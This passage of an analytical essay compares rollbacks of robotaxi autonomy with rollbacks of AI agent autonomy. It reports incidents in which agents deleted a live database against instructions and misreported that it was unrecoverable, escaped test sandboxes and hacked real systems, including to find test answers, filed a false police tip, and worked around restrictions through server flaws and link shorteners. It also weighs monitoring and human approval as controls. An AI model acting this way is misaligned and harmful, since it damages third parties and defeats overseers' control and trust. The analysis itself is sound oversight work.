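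Waymo's filing mentions no collisions with the children who get on and off those buses. But in January 2026 one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating, according to Claims Journal. That crash did not lead to a reversal either.

### How Waymo approves driverless releases

On its safety page, Waymo describes its crash comparison as "retrospective validation" and says it uses its safety case, not the comparison, to decide whether new software is ready. Before it expands, the company also runs trials on closed courses and then tests in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

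The recall filings show what happens after a release, which outsiders rarely see. Waymo's Field Safety Committee can restrict the cars within a day, while the Safety Board takes longer to decide whether the fault warrants a recall. This allows Waymo to limit the harm from a fault before fully understanding it. In April and May, the committee restricted the cars, a step Cruise's leaders had refused to take the day after the dragging. But the committee responded more slowly in the autumn, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this arrangement.

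Outsiders can check the crash comparison in some detail. Waymo (2025) lists downloadable files with the miles driven in each location, each crash report's identifier, and the benchmark figures. A researcher can match the crashes to NHTSA's public records, try a different benchmark and see how much the result changes.

Outsiders can check much less about the decision to release a new version, because they cannot compare its test results with the criteria it had to meet or see which known hazards Waymo accepted. The crash files also leave out most near misses. A car that drives into a closed lane and touches nothing adds miles to the record but no crash, so Waymo could publish its best safety figures yet even if the DMV was right to call its freeway driving a hazard.

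Even the recall filings can lag behind changes in Waymo's operations. In the version it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo gave no date for a repair and promised an update once there was one. Only the 2 July version disclosed that freeway driving had resumed a week earlier.

### Sound decisions, other remedies or luck

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers in every city with enough miles to compare, and the early results match the recent ones, so luck does not explain the record. If the acceptable risk is that of an average human driver, Waymo's current service without safety drivers easily meets that standard for injuries.

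That is weaker evidence about the decision in 2020, because nearly all of the miles came later, with different software and in more cities. The 7.1 million miles in the earlier study were driven closer to that decision, and their low injury rate is a good sign. But at today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have had none about 22% of the time. The risk of first removing drivers from the public service was probably acceptable, but how Waymo reached that decision is largely unknown because the safety case behind it is not public.

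Waymo's lack of reversals adds very little to the crash data, which deserve far more weight. Waymo usually responds to faults with new software or a domain restriction. In the earlier example, the absence of reversals at an operator that responds this way lowered the probability of a premature removal by only one percentage point.

Luck may matter more on freeways. If each entry into a closed lane had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of eleven entries without one. The true risk may be much lower, but eleven entries without a collision can't establish that. They also amount to fewer than eleven independent tests, because several cars entered the same closure on the same night or within days of each other. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments suggest that managers would find the lack of injuries reassuring. If one of those cars had hit a road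 worker in October, people would now describe Waymo's return to the freeways much as they describe Cruise's expansion, although Waymo would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

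## Rolling back the autonomy of AI agents

AI companies have also let software act with less supervision and later taken some of that freedom back. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. In the best-documented cases, the organisations in charge cut off the agents' access or paused their work. None of these organisations relied mainly on having a person check the agents' actions again, which would be the equivalent of putting a safety driver back.

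### What an agent's autonomy consists of

An agent's autonomy depends on which actions it may take without approval and which systems it can reach. Suppose Marlow, the invented taxi company, uses an agent to handle complaints. At first a clerk approves every refund. After three good months, Marlow lets the agent pay refunds without approval, which is roughly like removing a safety driver. The agent then starts refunding people who never took a ride.

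| Marlow's response | What changes | Counterpart in vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Restore approval | A clerk approves every refund again | Reversal |
| Withdraw access | The agent can no longer reach the payment system | Domain restriction |
| Narrow the tasks | The agent handles only lost property | Domain restriction |
| Stop the agent | Clerks answer all complaints | Grounding |
| Change the software | The agent gets new instructions or a filter for odd refunds | Recall by software update |

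Unlike a safety driver, an approver has to agree before the agent acts, so approval is better at preventing irreversible mistakes. But the approver may see only a short request, and a request to refund a ride that never took place can look normal.

Marlow could also tell the agent not to pay refunds. An instruction is weaker than taking away the agent's access, because it works only if the agent follows it.

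### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, an American software company. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored.

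Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Within days, Replit began automatically separating the agent's development database from the live one. It also started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. The separation is a domain restriction, since the agent could still act on its own but no longer had access to the live database, where it had done the damage.

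Replit has not published what it knew about this risk beforehand. But software teams have long kept development work separate from live data, because human programmers also delete things by accident. Replit lacked this standard precaution, which is moderate evidence that its decision to give the agent this access was premature in process.

### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Willison (2026), the model then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Anthropic checked its own records and found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into real systems. These incidents involved six of 141,006 evaluation runs.

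Anthropic's models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In one incident, Claude put a software package online and 15 real systems installed it, which let Claude obtain and use a security company's credentials. In another, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them.

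Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and shut down its riskier training environments for several weeks. These measures were comparable to grounding a driverless fleet, and most had ended by 31 August, when Anthropic described them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The tests resumed with an automated filter that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

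Nobody had decided to give these agents internet access, so the incidents are a little like a driverless car leaving a test track through a gate that someone left open. Anthropic should instead be criticised for largely depending on a single layer of defence, which it admits it did. It also says that its earlier system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, had described both of the faults it found in the models: a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that suited them, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Relying on one safeguard despite these known faults is fairly strong evidence of a poor process.

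The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, which suggested that the targets were simulated. But when Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model still took offensive actions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the tools a real attacker has. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is.

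UK AISI published an incident report on 4 August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Cruise could not have expected to find its dragging fault in a million miles of road testing, but AISI's problem would have been easy to find. If about one run in five goes wrong, ten closely watched runs have about a 90% chance of exposing the fault. AISI may have had good results with earlier models and assumed the next one would behave similarly. In that case, the original decision to allow internet access may have been sound but not very robust.

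### Anthropic's suspension of internet access

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further incidents from the company's own tests and internal work. Anthropic's models had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

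The incident that drew the most attention began on 18 July. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, though the page contained no description. It left the contact fields empty and submitted the form.

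The Claude model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police around 7 October. The Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then, but found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

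Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is another domain restriction. The agents still act without approval, but in places with fewer outsiders to harm.

The condition for restoring access is sensible but hard for outsiders to check, since Anthropic has not said what detection rate it would count as reliable. Anthropic has built tools that blocked all of the described cases in tests, but this is mildly reassuring at best, because the engineers already knew those cases when they built the tools. Waymo also designed its June repair for closed freeway lanes in response to known failures, and its cars drove into more closed lanes in the autumn.

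Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction when it cannot finish its task. In one case, a model that could not reach a university's online tool found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic thinks the police tip happened for a different reason, that the model was only producing example content, as it had been told to. Training against persistence would therefore do little to prevent another false tip, but one more line in the instructions might have prevented this one.

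Leaving internet access on in August and September looks worse than allowing it in the first place. By 4 August, Anthropic could read in AISI's report what its model had done with internet access that testers had deliberately given it. By the end of that month, Anthropic was asking outside testers to run hacking tests without the internet by default, and had admitted that its monitoring work had missed evaluations. Yet other internal tests stayed online. The new filter looked for escape attempts and unexpected internet access, but the model that sent the tip was supposed to be on the web.

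Anthropic searched for more incidents during those weeks. Its first scan had missed one from January, so it checked about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It found nothing else as serious as the four known break-ins, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The false tip was either outside that search or not serious enough to count. This is moderate evidence that the decision to keep access on came too early, though the limited harm suggests the risk may have been acceptable.

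### Would a human approver have helped?

The table applies three of the earlier questions about reversals to each case. The answers in the last column are judgments that nobody has tested.

| Case | Was the fault there when the agent got its autonomy? | Was it on file? | Would an approver have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Probably | The general hazard was well known; Replit's records are not public | Almost certainly |
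| Anthropic's hacking tests | Yes, though nobody meant to grant the access | Yes, in earlier system cards | Probably, if the approver realised the target was real |
| AISI's hacking test | Yes | The model's tendencies were; AISI's own risk assessment is not public | Probably |
| Anthropic's other tests | Yes | Similar tendencies were; the gap in the instructions apparently was not | The police tip, almost certainly; the server flaw, less surely |

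The second column is easier to fill in for AI agents than for cars, because a particular version of an AI model usually stays the same after release, while Waymo's software keeps changing. Engineers can also run that version again on the same task, as Anthropic did with its altered transcript. If they still have the old model and instructions, they can find out fairly easily whether a fault was there from the start.

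The last column makes approval look better than it would be in practice. If each of Anthropic's 141,006 runs involved 50 actions, there would be about 7 million to approve. A person who spent 20 seconds on each would need about 4,900 eight-hour days. Most of the requests would also be harmless, and people who approve harmless requests all day get careless. Something similar happened at Anthropic when automated monitors flagged faulty training environments and human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms.

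Approval would be much more practical if it were required for only a few kinds of action, such as sending a form to an outside organisation or deleting live data. An approver who saw only those requests could have caught both the false tip and the Replit deletion. The rule would disrupt little work and apply only at dangerous moments, like a rule that a robotaxi must stay still after it hits what might be a person.

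### Why few rollbacks may mean little

A company can roll back only the autonomy it knows is causing trouble. The January incident went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. An outsider who saw no rollback during those months might have concluded that the agents were behaving well.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 30% of a company's decisions to extend autonomy are premature in risk. If the company notices every problem that follows, it rolls back 90% of the premature decisions and 20% of the sound ones. A decision it never rolls back then has a 5% chance of being premature. If it notices one in five problems, the rollback rates fall to 18% and 4%, and that chance rises to 27%, close to the original 30%. In this example, the absence of a rollback is much weaker evidence that a decision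 was sound when the company misses most problems.

METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that this risk was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

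As with the two senses of "premature", a risk can be low without good evidence that it is low. METR thought the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A more capable model would also need a new assessment, because METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low was the model's limited capabilities.

In May 2026, METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. That report argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Neither the May review nor the October one shows that Anthropic gave its agents too much freedom. But the doubts METR raised in October about detection make a lack of rollbacks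 at Anthropic less reassuring than it would be at a company with proven monitoring.

Companies may also lose track of how much freedom their agents have. The commentator Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

### How users extend and withdraw autonomy

Ordinary users make similar decisions every day on a much smaller scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, found that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

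Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in, which makes them more like safety drivers. But an interruption is a takeover rather than a reversal, because the user can correct the agent and then let it continue without approval.

The pattern could mean that people learn when to trust the agent, that they get tired of clicking "approve", or that those who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions. The figures don't show which explanation is right, so the fact that users give agents more autonomy over time is weak evidence that doing so is safe.

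The same study estimated that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. Even at that rate, an agent that takes thousands of actions could take some irreversible ones, and restoring approval afterwards would not undo them.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Agents have no unit of exposure as useful as the mile. Anthropic's first count of break-ins comes to one incident per 47,000 evaluation runs, while its wider search found four in 481 million transcripts, or one per 120 million. The rate fell about 2,500-fold because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was much less likely, not because the models had become that much safer. AISI's agents, by contrast, misbehaved in about one run in five. A company could make its record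 look excellent or terrible by choosing what to divide by. The risk per mile also differs between quiet and busy streets, but by much less.

Companies also replace models within months. Anthropic's incidents in 2026 involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Haiku 4.5 and an internal research model. By the time anyone has enough evidence about one model, its users may have moved on to the next. One model's good record is weak evidence about its successor, because a more capable model can find ways around restrictions that stopped the last one. Faults seem more likely to persist, since Anthropic had described both of the tendencies behind the July incidents in earlier models.

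One model can also run as thousands of copies that repeat the same mistake, so their failures are not independent. Robotaxis in a fleet share software too, and up to 100 stopped in Wuhan on the same evening, but a company has to build every extra car, while it can start another thousand agents in an afternoon. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first count affected the same organisation, though Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to coordinate with other agents.

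Outsiders know much less about agents' failures than about car crashes. Driverless operators in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA, but AI companies have no comparably broad duty. Anthropic published its October cases voluntarily. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from organisations that look for incidents and publish them, and ranking companies by known incidents would partly make those organisations look worse for doing so.

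Finally, many rollbacks require little of the company making them. Waymo would have needed thousands of trained people to put safety drivers back in its recalled cars, whereas Anthropic could cut off its evaluations from the internet without taking anything from its customers. Axios notes in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work but neither was stopping.

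An easy rollback is only weak evidence that the original decision was wrong, as is a reversal by an operator that reverses readily. But delaying an easy rollback is also harder to excuse. Anthropic could have taken its evaluations offline in August about as easily as in October.
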